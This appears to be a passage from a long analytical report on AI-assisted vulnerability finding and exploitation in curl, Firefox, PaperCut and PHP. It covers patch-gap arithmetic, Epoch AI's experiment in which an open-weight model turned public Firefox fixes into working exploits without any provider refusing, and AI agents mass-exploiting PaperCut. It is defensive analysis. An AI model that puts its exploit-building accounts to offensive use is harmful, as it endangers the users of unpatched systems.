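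There are several possible reasons for this. Mythos had already searched curl and the team had fixed what it found, so the remaining flaws were ones that Mythos tended to miss. The software around a model also affects what it finds, because it controls which code the model reads and what tests it can run. Fort argues that this software matters more than the model. AISLE's engineers had also been working on curl for about a year and knew it well. The other scanners may also have detected some of the same oddities but classed them as too trivial to report.

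A scan that finds nothing is still useful because it suggests that an attacker with the same tool and a similar budget would also find little, which takes away the easiest way to build a stockpile. It gives much less protection against an attacker with a different tool, and defenders may not know which tools those attackers have. Stenberg writes that countless people and AI systems probe curl every day and that the team cannot tell how many or who they are.

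### Why severity matters more than the count

The flaw that Anthropic reported in September shows how a serious flaw differs from the dozens of minor ones. It is a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory but later uses it as if it still held the old contents. An attack would require curl to be uploading a file to a malicious server, which pauses the upload and then cancels it without closing the connection. Curl then releases the memory that described the transfer but keeps a reference to it.

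When curl later shuts down, it sends the server a request that reveals where things are in its memory, then downloads data from the server into memory it has already released. Part of that memory used to hold the address of the code to run next. The server can replace that address with one it chooses, and curl then runs the attacker's code.

The curl team rated this flaw high severity, the third to get that rating since 2021. The team did not rate it critical because the attack is very hard to carry out. The upload must be about 135 kilobytes, the attacker has only about 23 bytes to work with, and the pattern of memory use varies between systems. In most cases the program would simply crash.

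Many of the minor flaws would be even less useful, and an intelligence agency would gain almost nothing by storing them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, complains that AI models now combine options in bizarre sequences that no real application is likely to use. A long list of minor flaws can even be good news if capable searchers are looking for serious flaws and mostly finding trivial ones. By this measure, curl looks much closer to running out of serious flaws than the raw count suggests, although an attacker would need only one high-severity flaw that they could exploit.

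Flaw counts also change for reasons unrelated to the code. The curl team has been raising its threshold for a low-severity flaw, so it now treats some reports it would once have counted as ordinary bugs. This lowers curl's count, while Mozilla's new way of listing flaws raises Firefox's.

Severity ratings are hard to compare because each project defines them differently. Mozilla rates a flaw high if it causes certain kinds of memory error during normal browsing. It assumes that somebody could exploit the flaw with enough effort, and does not usually build an exploit to check. Most of its high-severity flaws would not be enough to take over a computer, because an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox, which confines each website's code. The curl team looks more closely at what an attack would involve before it rates a flaw high, so 108 high-severity flaws in one Firefox release do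 not mean that Firefox is 108 times worse than curl.

### Estimating how many flaws are left

A better way to judge what remains is capture–recapture, the ecologists' method of counting fish, applied to two searches of the same code. Suppose that one search finds 40 flaws, a second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the flaws in the program, its 30 flaws are 30% of the total, so there are about 100. In general,

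total ≈ (first search × second search) ÷ overlap

or here 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The two searches found 58 different flaws between them, which leaves about 42 that nobody has found. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With eight flaws in common it would be 150, and with 16 it would be 75.

The estimate is usually too low because real searches are rarely independent. In the simplest case, both searches miss the same flaws. If the program had another 400 flaws that neither search could detect, the searches would still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 100 even though the program had 500. Two AI models trained on similar code may well miss the same flaws.

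A shared taste for easy flaws has a similar effect. Suppose that the program really has 200 flaws, of which 40 are easy and 160 are hard:

| | Easy flaws (40) | Hard flaws (160) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 24 (60%) | 16 (10%) | 40 |
| Second search | 18 (45%) | 12 (7.5%) | 30 |
| Expected overlap | 10.8 | 1.2 | 12 |

The estimate is again 100, half the true number, because nearly all of the overlap comes from the easy flaws. A high overlap can therefore give false comfort, since it may mean that the program has few flaws left, or only that both searchers looked where flaws are easy to find. If two teams instead agree to search different parts of a program, their overlap will be small and the estimate too high.

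The public records of Firefox and curl don't allow an estimate of this kind, because developers fix flaws as they learn of them and a later search can't find the same ones again. In curl, for example, AISLE could not have found the flaws that Mythos had found and the curl team had already removed. OpenAI's figures for Firefox come a little closer because they include 30 known flaws that GPT-6 Cyber showed were more serious than Mozilla had thought, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). But that number leaves out any known flaws that the model found but did not show to be more serious. A proper test would give the same frozen version of a program to several teams and have each report everything it found, including flaws already on the developers' list.

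### New code refills the pool

Even a perfect count of the flaws would soon be out of date, because both programs keep changing. A large batch like April's comes partly from a backlog of old flaws, such as those that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. Once that backlog is cleared, only new code can add more flaws.

Mozilla plans to have its AI system check each change as developers add it to Firefox, which would catch some flaws before they reach users. In the earlier example of a program that gains 100 flaws a year, each lasting seven years, checks that caught 70% of new flaws would cut the long-run total from 700 to 210. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the flaws they missed would tend to be harder to find and would last longer than average.

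Fixes are code too, and they can be incomplete. Stenberg has noticed that whenever curl announces a set of flaws, researchers immediately use AI models to search the fixes for omissions and for similar mistakes nearby, and some find them. Developers can also reduce the number of flaws by deleting code, as the curl team did this autumn when it dropped an old login method called NTLM.

### How the flood changed curl

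Small projects in 2026 were short of people to deal with the reports. By the spring, curl had almost stopped receiving AI-generated reports of invented flaws. Stenberg describes the new problem as a large volume of good reports, which is harder to handle because even a trivial flaw has to be assessed and fixed, while a false report can be discarded once somebody has checked it. Two weeks after the 45 reports arrived, 11 of the bugs in them were still unfixed.

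Stenberg wrote in October that the main developers were close to the limit of what they could manage, and the project changed its rules. Since 26 October, anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity in curl has had to report it publicly on the project's ordinary bug tracker. Only high and critical flaws stay private until a fix is out. Over 90% of the reports in recent years were below high severity.

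The team hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes before each release. It considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but the CVE system allows appeals, so someone else could have catalogued them.

The drawback is that attackers can now read about minor flaws in curl several weeks before the release that fixes them. Stenberg acknowledges that this gives them slightly more time to attack, and says he sees no way to avoid it.

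## Do fixes reach machines before attackers use them?

The curl team accepts a few weeks of exposure because the flaws it lists publicly are minor. If a flaw is serious, a delay that long can cancel the benefit of finding it, because a fix doesn't protect a machine until it is installed there.

Several people and organizations have to act before a fix reaches a machine. Hall's list of steps begins with an attack, but when a defender finds the flaw first, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's developers. After the developers release a fix, other companies may have to build it into their own products, such as firewalls, before the owner of each machine can install it.

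### Where flaws wait

Project Glasswing provides an unusually detailed record of these steps. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to find flaws in important software before attackers with similar AI models could. By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress had come to depend on how fast people could check, report and fix flaws, rather than on how fast anyone could find them.

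Anthropic keeps a public count for the open-source part of this work, which covers programs whose source code anyone can read. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to developers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by developers | 3,635 |
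| Fixed by developers | 629 |

Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reported flaws. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to developers and acknowledges that some may be false alarms. Many other flaws that the firms confirmed have not gone to developers, because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report them.

Most reported flaws are still waiting for a fix. By May, developers had fixed 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November they had fixed 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Between the two dates, the total of reported flaws grew by roughly 150 a week, while developers fixed about 23 a week. At 23 fixes a week, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing backlog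 even if no new reports came in, though they will reject some of the reports.

### The dispute over Glasswing's results

In June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that developers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic would not release details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, is the most persistent critic. In November, its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compared 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and called the result a "staggering failure".

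Comparing the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws is too harsh, because most of those flaws haven't been reported to a developer who could fix them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the dashboard counts 629 fixes. Anthropic identifies a flaw in the ledger only after the time it allows for a fix has run out, which may explain part of the difference. The two counts are 4% and 12% of reported flaws, both low rates.

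Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise is little evidence of how often outsiders rediscover these flaws. VulnCheck also reads it as a sign that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports sit in the queue, which does not fit that definition. The rise does make Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2% less convincing, because that figure counts duplicates, and flaws that developers decline to fix, as correct findings.

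VulnCheck traced 442 published CVEs to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks using only two of them. Most of the flaws may be of little use to an attacker, like most of curl's. The programme may also be working, since makers usually publish a flaw once they have a fix for it. The figure leaves out attacks that nobody noticed and the thousands of flaws that are still secret and unfixed, which are the ones an adversary would most want.

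Even the 629 fixes are only fixes in the developers' own code. Anthropic notes that they may not be widely installed.

### Why a published fix helps attackers

Developers repair a flaw by changing the code that contains it. Anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see what changed and work out what was wrong. An attacker can then study a few lines known to have contained a flaw, rather than search millions of lines for one that may not exist.

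Keeping source code secret gives limited protection, because a skilled person can compare the compiled program before and after a patch. Few people could do this quickly, but AI models now can. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (an "N-day" is a flaw that is already public) tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could turn recent patches into exploits. The model succeeded with 8 of 18 Firefox patches. From 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, it built eight exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Anthropic adds that a real campaign also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection.

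Attackers sometimes don't need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Open-source projects usually handle serious flaws under an embargo, in which the few people who know agree to keep quiet until a fix is ready. If a rumour is enough, one careless remark during the embargo can let an attacker find the flaw before then.

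### Seven days of exposure

Suppose that developers publish a fix on day 0, in the public copy of their source code. An attacker has a working exploit by day 2. The developers release the new version on day 7, and a user installs it on day 9. The attacker can use the exploit against that user from day 2 until day 9, which is seven days. In general,

days of exposure = day of installation − day the exploit is ready

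or zero if the installation comes first. The patch gap in this example lasts nine days, but for two of them the attacker has nothing to use. The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change | Exploit ready | Release | Installation | Days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 2 | Day 7 | Day 9 | 7 |
| The attacker needs only 12 hours | Day 0.5 | Day 7 | Day 9 | 8.5 |
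| The flaw leaks before the fix | Day −4 | Day 7 | Day 9 | 13 |
| The release follows a day after the fix | Day 2 | Day 1 | Day 3 | 1 |
| The fix stays private until release | Day 9 | Day 7 | Day 9 | 0 |
| The fix stays private, but the user waits 30 days | Day 9 | Day 7 | Day 37 | 28 |

Once attackers can build an exploit in only two days, building it faster gains them little. Defenders' delays now cause nearly all of the exposure, and users who are slow to install a fix can lose all the benefit of the developer's careful work.

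Faster patching cannot stop attackers who exploit a flaw before a fix exists. GreyNoise is a company that runs decoy systems across the internet to record attacks. Its *Threat Insights* describes eight surges of activity against Cisco equipment before Cisco announced a severe flaw in it, the earliest by 39 days. The surges do not prove that anyone knew about that particular flaw.

### Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox

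In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with little money could exploit the patch gap (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The group used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. For each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, it gave the model only the information that was public on the release date, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

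It succeeded against all six versions, for about $1,000 each. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. None of the companies providing access to the model refused the work, which Ament and colleagues had described as a security exercise.

The $1,000 is the cost of one attack after the setup was complete. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. A criminal group starting from nothing would also have to pay some of that, but only once.

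Published fixes alone also did not give the model enough to attack the most recent versions of Firefox. The browser's other protections still kept it from reaching the file, so the attacks needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Because the attacks needed both flaws, this fix should make later attacks of this kind harder, even before other fixes reach users.

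Epoch AI also spent about $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome, but they failed. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger model might have succeeded, and they do not say whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

This result matters because an adversary that has lost its stockpile can use the defenders' own fixes to find replacements. Each replacement works only briefly, but new ones keep arriving. Firefox 159 fixed 167 flaws after two weeks, or about 84 a week. If every fix were public for a week before users received it, about 84 publicly fixed flaws would still be present on users' machines at any time, by the arithmetic Geer and Callas borrowed from epidemiology. Most would be of little use alone. But if developers fixed flaws twice as fast without releasing the fixes any faster, that number would double.

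### PaperCut: an attack four days after the patch

A real campaign against PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing, followed almost the same course. Attackers were already using two flaws in the software when PaperCut published emergency patches on 27 August 2026, according to SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* (2026). The first victims therefore had no chance to patch.

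Most of the known damage came later, from an attacker who apparently started with the patch. GreyNoise (2026) had been watching a server used by this attacker, probably a Russian speaker, and could reconstruct the work almost minute by minute. On the afternoon of 31 August, the attacker downloaded PaperCut's announcement and the versions of the software from before and after the fix. AI agents compared the two versions and built exploits. Just under four hours after starting with an empty workspace, the attacker was running commands on a victim's server in Australia.

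The full campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the evening of 2 September, the attacker had compromised at least 440 PaperCut systems. GreyNoise could identify 395 of the affected organisations, in 48 countries.

The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the systems but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. GreyNoise says this is partly because the attacker had not yet followed up on every break-in. At one target, a filtering service from the internet company Cloudflare blocked the attack before it reached PaperCut. GreyNoise concludes that ordinary hardening still helps against attackers who use AI.

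Any organisation that installed the patch within four days was safe from this campaign. In 2017, WannaCry arrived eight weeks after Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue. An administrator who took a month to test and install updates would have escaped WannaCry but been too late for the 2026 campaign.

### PHP: millions of attempts and few break-ins

The two PHP flaws of October 2026, together known as PHP2Shell, looked far more dangerous. They let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The developers had planned to keep the details secret until a release at 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the news got out early.

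*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects the accounts of companies that dealt with the attacks. Amazon found an attempt against one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the fix, and could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. Several other attackers made attempts in the hours before the fix came out. OffSeq, a security company, reports in *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) that its decoys received the earliest suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Neither record shows that an attack would have worked on a real website.

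Some website operators were delayed because they spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell whether they had it, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Others took their sites offline until they could patch. A day after the release, the search company Censys counted more than 41 million exposed PHP services on affected versions and about one million on fixed ones, or 2% of the total. The true share of fixed services may have been higher, because some suppliers add a fix to an old version without changing its main version number.

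The expected catastrophe did not follow. In *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reported that by 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026) the same the next day for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. Most of the exploits in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions. On real servers, a standard protection that makes the layout of memory unpredictable blocked them, although VulnCheck had privately found a way past it.

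A small number of confirmed attacks appeared within days. The US cybersecurity agency announced on 26 October that attackers were using the flaws, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported that the feared mass attacks had still not happened. By 29 October, GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks.

*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) covers a more worrying campaign, described by the security company Dream. From about 19,000 firewalls that contained PHP, an attacker selected 240 in four countries and broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October. The attacker had built a private exploit for that make of firewall and combined it with a Linux flaw to take full control. After finding that two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation linked to the US government, the attacker concentrated on those. Dream attributed the campaign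 to a Chinese group because of the language, tools and AI models involved, but this evidence is suggestive, not conclusive.

In December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) asked whether the whole response had been an overreaction. Mass attacks failed to appear mainly because the flaws were hard to exploit on an ordinary server. Fast patching may have prevented some attacks, but tens of millions of services were apparently still open a day after the release. PaperCut's flaws affected far fewer machines but did more known damage, because an attacker could use them reliably everywhere. For a state that wants a few particular targets, however, the firewall campaign is the better guide. An attacker willing to tailor an exploit could still get in two or three days after the fix.

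### Machines that get fixes late or never

A machine may also run a version that has no fix. The PHP flaws affected versions as old as 5.4, but the October release fixed only versions 8.2 and later. Arghire (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that many servers run outdated versions.

Fixes reach industrial equipment even more slowly. RAND gives a figure of one minor update every 178 days for industrial control systems. At that rate, a fix ready at a random moment would wait an average of 89 days for the next update, unless the maker issued a special one. A factory may then have to wait until its production line stops to install it. Small organisations also tend to respond more slowly than large ones, mainly because they have fewer people to do the work.

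As a result, old exploits stay useful for years. In some of the PaperCut attacks, the attacker took over the network using two Windows flaws from 2021 that the organisation had never patched. GreyNoise's *Spike in Attacks Targeting Digital Video Recorders in Ukraine* (2026) describes a surge of attempts to use a 2021 flaw in equipment from the camera maker Hikvision. The surge ran from 21 September to 1 October 2026, as Russian strikes on Ukraine increased. An attacker who controls a recorder could watch an area before and after a strike. It is unknown how many of the attempts worked.

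An exploit like this costs an adversary almost nothing, and the adversary would still have it after losing its secret stockpile. Exposing the exploit does not help either, because it is already public. Defenders can make it useless only by getting each owner to update or replace their machines. This is much easier when the adversary is targeting one well-run ministry than when it can use any camera near a railway line.

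### When the patch does the damage

Administrators have good reason to hesitate before installing an update, because it can stop a working system and sometimes does more immediate harm than the flaw it fixes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. The update was meant to help CrowdStrike's software recognise new methods of attack, and the company had not tried it on a small group of customers first.

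Whether to test an update before installing it depends on the expected cost of a faulty update and the expected cost of an attack during the delay. As an invented example, suppose that one update in 100 breaks something at a hospital, at a cost of $200,000, and that a week of testing would catch every such fault. Testing then saves an average of $2,000 per update. If a successful attack would cost $5 million and each day of exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of one, a week's delay costs an average of $3,500, so the hospital should install the update at once. If attackers needed a month to build an exploit, a week's delay would add no risk of attack and the hospital should test first. At a chemical plant where a faulty update costs $2 million, testing saves an average of $20,000 per update, so waiting makes sense even with the original daily risk of attack.

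Hurried fixes can also be incomplete. In November, the PHP developers had to correct their first fix for PHP2Shell in a release that patched seven critical flaws (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Administrators who had rushed to install the October version had to update again about four weeks later.

### Which remedies would help most?

Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until release, which is the most effective change in the worked example because it denies the attacker a head start. This is difficult for open-source projects, which normally write and review code in public. An embargo can also fail even when the developers keep to it, as happened in the PHP leak. Once the fix is released, attackers can compare the old and new versions, so keeping it private until then protects only people who update quickly.

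More frequent releases get fixes to all users sooner. A fix finished at a random time waits an average of 14 days if releases come every four weeks, and three and a half days if they come weekly. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week (for Firefox, this presumably counts the smaller updates between its fortnightly versions). Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly releases are fast enough, because GLM 5.3 built its exploits in under two days. They also suggest that developers avoid publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could chain.

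Neither change helps a user who ignores the update, so automatic installation probably offers the largest gain for ordinary computers. A hosting company can also install fixes for its customers. DreamHost installed the PHP fixes across its whole network, so its customers did not each have to find out whether they were affected. But a faulty update can also reach everyone at once. Makers can limit this risk by sending an update to a small group first, though this leaves everyone else exposed for longer. An attacker who takes over the update system gets the same reach, as NotPetya's developers did with the Ukrainian tax program.

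When a fix can't be installed right away, a filter in front of the machine can block known attacks in the meantime, as Cloudflare's did for one PaperCut user. Releasing fixes faster doesn't help devices whose makers no longer issue them. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Greig that owners of such devices affected by PHP2Shell should replace them and take them off the network quickly.

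## Can design make the remaining flaws worthless?

A flaw that nobody can use is harmless even on a device that gets its fixes late or never. Developers can therefore change a system's design to prevent a whole class of flaws, or to make the remaining ones worth little to an attacker.

Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, describes an old web application in which every database query had the same weakness. The program pasted visitors' text into its commands, so a visitor could type a command of their own (an attack called SQL injection). The team wrote a single function that kept commands and visitors' text apart, instead of checking the queries one by one. They moved every query to that function and added an automatic check that rejected any query made another way. This removed thousands of flaws in a week or two and kept new ones out. Gaynor, who works at Anthropic,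 believes similar changes could deal with six of the ten main causes of the flaws that attackers were known to be using in 2025.

A defender who removes a whole class of flaws does not need to know which ones the adversary holds, because the secret ones are removed too.

### Memory-safe languages

The most important class of flaws is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from a US think tank, attributes around 70% of the flaws in C and C++ code to these errors. Both languages require the programmer to keep track of memory.

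Wallach (2026) shows the problem with a tiny password checker written in C. The program copies whatever the user types into a space meant for a few characters. It stores the result of the password check right next to that space. A long input overflows the space and changes the result, so the program lets in someone who does not know the password.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust rule out memory errors like these. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory. It rejects any program that might use memory after releasing it, the mistake behind curl's high-severity flaw. The finished program also checks each access to a list and stops if the access falls outside it. Programmers can mark a block of code as "unsafe" to do things the compiler cannot check, such as calling a library written in C.

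The best evidence that this works comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google began writing much of its new Android code in Rust, and the number of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that these flaws made up less than 20% of Android's total in 2025, for the first time. The drop in the count is stronger evidence than the drop in the share, since the share could also fall if other flaws became more common.

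Vander Stoep also compares the density of flaws. Google has historically found about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines of C and C++. In Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, it had found one, which it caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, a 5,000-fold difference, though an estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to search it. But even if they had missed 99 of every 100 flaws, the density would be 20 per million lines, still one-fiftieth of that in C and C++.

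### What a safe language leaves

A Rust program can still do the wrong thing with memory it is allowed to use. The clearest example is uutils, a Rust rewrite of coreutils, the basic Linux commands for copying, moving and deleting files. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, had the security firm Zellic audit it. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports 73 findings from the first round, seven of them critical, and 40 more from a second round.

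corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch* points out that none of the 44 flaws Canonical then catalogued was a memory error, while the older version in C has had several in recent years. The largest group of flaws in the Rust version came from timing. A command would check what a file name referred to and then act on that name in a separate step. In between, an attacker could replace the file with a link to another one, such as the system's password file, which the command would then overwrite if an administrator was running it. The compiler cannot catch this because each step is valid and the change happens outside the program.

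Funk (2026) reports in *uutils coreutils CVEs* that the C version already handled several of these cases safely. Funk is one of the C version's developers and so has a stake in the comparison, but Canonical also decided to keep the C versions of the copy, move and delete commands in Ubuntu 26.04. Most of the flaws would help only an attacker who already has some access to the machine, so they could serve as a later step in an exploit chain but would rarely provide the initial access.

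### Sandboxes and random memory layouts

Large programs will contain C and C++ for years, so developers also try to limit what an attacker gains from a memory error. This is worthwhile partly because attackers reuse their methods, so blocking one method can stop many exploits. DARPA's *Disrupting Exploitable Patterns in Software to Make Systems Safer* (2021) explains that attackers often reach a flaw by misusing a system's ordinary features. A patch usually stops one exploit but leaves those features available for use with the next flaw.

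Firefox's sandbox runs each website in a process with few powers, separate from a "parent" process that can open files and control the browser. But the two processes have to exchange messages, and the code that handles those messages can have flaws. Claude Mythos Preview found several such flaws in Firefox, including one that let a hijacked website process corrupt the parent's memory by timing its messages precisely.

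Mozilla removed one route out of Firefox's sandbox by changing the browser's design. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects take their default behaviour. Changing a template in the parent process changed every object that relied on it. Mozilla stopped fixing these escapes one at a time and made the templates read-only by default. When its engineers later read the logs of their AI searches, they found many attempts to escape this way, all of which had failed. The same models did find other ways out of the sandbox.

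Another common protection, address space layout randomisation (ASLR), loads programs at random places in memory. To take over a program, an exploit usually has to direct it to a particular piece of code, so the attacker needs to know where that code is. With 65,536 possible positions, a guess would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of working, and most wrong guesses would crash the program. ASLR blocked most of the PHP2Shell exploits on real servers.

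Address randomization fails if the attacker can learn an address. Code loaded as one block moves together, so one leaked address can reveal the position of everything else in the block. The attack on curl relied on a leak of this kind.

### Memory tagging on Apple devices

Memory tagging catches many memory errors as they happen. The processor gives each block of memory a secret tag, and a program must present the matching tag to use that block. Neighbouring blocks have different tags, so the processor stops a program that runs past the end of one block into the next. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the block, which catches programs that try to use an old reference to it. Arm's version has only 16 possible tags, so a random guess works about 6% of the time. But each wrong guess crashes the program and leaves a record, which may expose the exploit.

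Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* (MIE) describes a version of memory tagging that has been on by default since the iPhone 17, released in 2025. It combines tagging with software that keeps different types of data apart, and it prevents attackers from reading the tags, which must stay secret. Apple notes that researchers had bypassed tagging on Google's Pixel phones by measuring tiny timing differences that revealed the tags.

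Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild earlier exploit chains, including six that attackers had used on real devices, to work against MIE. It could not restore any of them, even by swapping in new flaws. Patching the flaws in those chains would have achieved much less, because an attacker can usually replace one memory error with another. Apple also wrote that "there's no such thing as perfect security", and MIE does leave some errors usable. For example, a program can write past one item but stay inside the same block, where the tag is the same.

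In May 2026 the security company Calif announced the first public exploit to get past MIE on a Mac. One of its researchers found the flaws on 25 April, and the team had a working exploit by 1 May. The exploit used two flaws to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. Mythos Preview found the flaws quickly because they belonged to familiar classes, but getting past MIE still took human expertise.

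This is a setback for a system that took Apple five years to build, but it is smaller than it may appear because the attacker must already be running a program on the Mac, whereas spyware has to break into an iPhone from outside. Apple can also fix the flaws and block the method.

### Removing features

The simplest way to make flaws unusable, however many there are, is to switch off the code that contains them. Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that Apple introduced in 2022, does this for people who may be targets of spyware. It blocks link previews, FaceTime calls from strangers and most types of message attachment, and it turns off some complex web technologies, including one that speeds up JavaScript.

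Features that stay on in Apple's Lockdown Mode can still contain flaws, and the mode removes functions that other people want, which is why Apple does not turn it on for everyone. Removing old features that almost nobody uses eliminates their flaws and inconveniences few people. One example is the old version of SMB that EternalBlue attacked. Another is Firefox's support for XSLT, an old language for converting documents, where Mozilla fixed several high-severity flaws that a browser without XSLT would not have had.

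### How layers multiply, and why they often fail together

These protections are most useful in combination. Suppose that an attacker must get through three layers, and has a 30% chance of holding a usable flaw in each. If the layers are independent, the chance of a full chain is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or 2.7%. Small improvements multiply in the same way. Cutting the chance at each layer from 30% to 10% makes a full chain 27 times less likely.

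However, layers are rarely independent. An attacker with the money and skill to find a flaw in one layer is more likely to find flaws in the others. A single flaw can also defeat more than one layer. The operating system enforces a browser's sandbox, so a flaw in the system's core may let an attacker escape the sandbox and take over the machine in one step. The table shows how much dependence between layers can matter.

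| Assumption | Chance of a full chain |
|---|---|
| 30% at each layer, independent | 2.7% |
| 10% at each layer, independent | 0.1% |
| Half of attackers have 55% at each layer, and half have 5% | 8.3% on average |
| 30% at each layer, plus a 10% chance of one flaw that defeats all three | 12.4% |

In the third row, the average chance of breaking each layer is still 30%, but a full chain is three times as likely as in the first row. Nearly all the danger comes from the skilled half of attackers, who have a 17% chance of completing a full chain. A defender worried about an intelligence agency should use that figure, because an average that includes amateurs understates the risk.

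Vander Stoep gives another reason why layers fail together. When code is full of memory errors, attackers can combine several to get past the protections meant to contain them. Safer languages therefore make the other layers more effective. The one flaw that Google found in Android's Rust code was in an unsafe block of an image library. Another layer, Android's memory allocator, made the flaw impossible to exploit by putting forbidden zones around large blocks of memory.

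### What exploit prices can show

If hardening works, exploits should become harder to make and cost more. Advertised prices have risen. Hackers could earn $1 million for an iPhone exploit in 2016. By 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero was offering up to $20 million for phone exploits, while its rivals Zerodium and Crowdfense were offering $2.5 million and $3 million. SecurityWeek, which reported these figures, noted that better defences had made it harder to attack a phone with a single flaw. The highest offers are usually for full chains of exploits that work remotely without any action by the victim.

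However, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which ranks the evidence behind well-known prices, classifies the $20 million as an offer rather than a sale. It gives more weight to the $900,000 that the security company Azimuth received for unlocking the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers.

People also use "the price of an exploit" for quite different purchases. Ellis (2026) explains in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a government may be paying for access that the seller keeps working as the target changes. A bug bounty buys only a report. We can therefore infer little about the others from a rise in one of these prices.

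Even a real rise in exploit prices could come either from hardening, which makes exploits scarcer, or from richer or more numerous buyers, who bid prices up. According to ForkLog, Zerodium became less competitive partly because rivals had much more money to spend. The number of sales would help separate the two causes, since scarcity should reduce it and higher demand should raise it, but brokers do not publish their sales.

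Hardening can even lower the price of an exploit by shortening its useful life. An exploit that costs $2.4 million and lasts two years gives access for $100,000 a month. If faster updates cut its life to six months, the same access costs $400,000 a month, and some buyers will no longer pay $2.4 million. The cost of maintaining access to a target therefore measures hardening better than the price of a single exploit.

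Comparing prices for different products at the same time avoids some of these problems. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* finds that Crowdfense pays far less for exploits against edge devices, such as the firewalls between a company's network and the internet, than for other exploits. Lower demand could explain part of the gap, but the PHP2Shell campaign showed that spies want to break into firewalls, so the low prices probably also mean that flaws in edge devices are easier to find.

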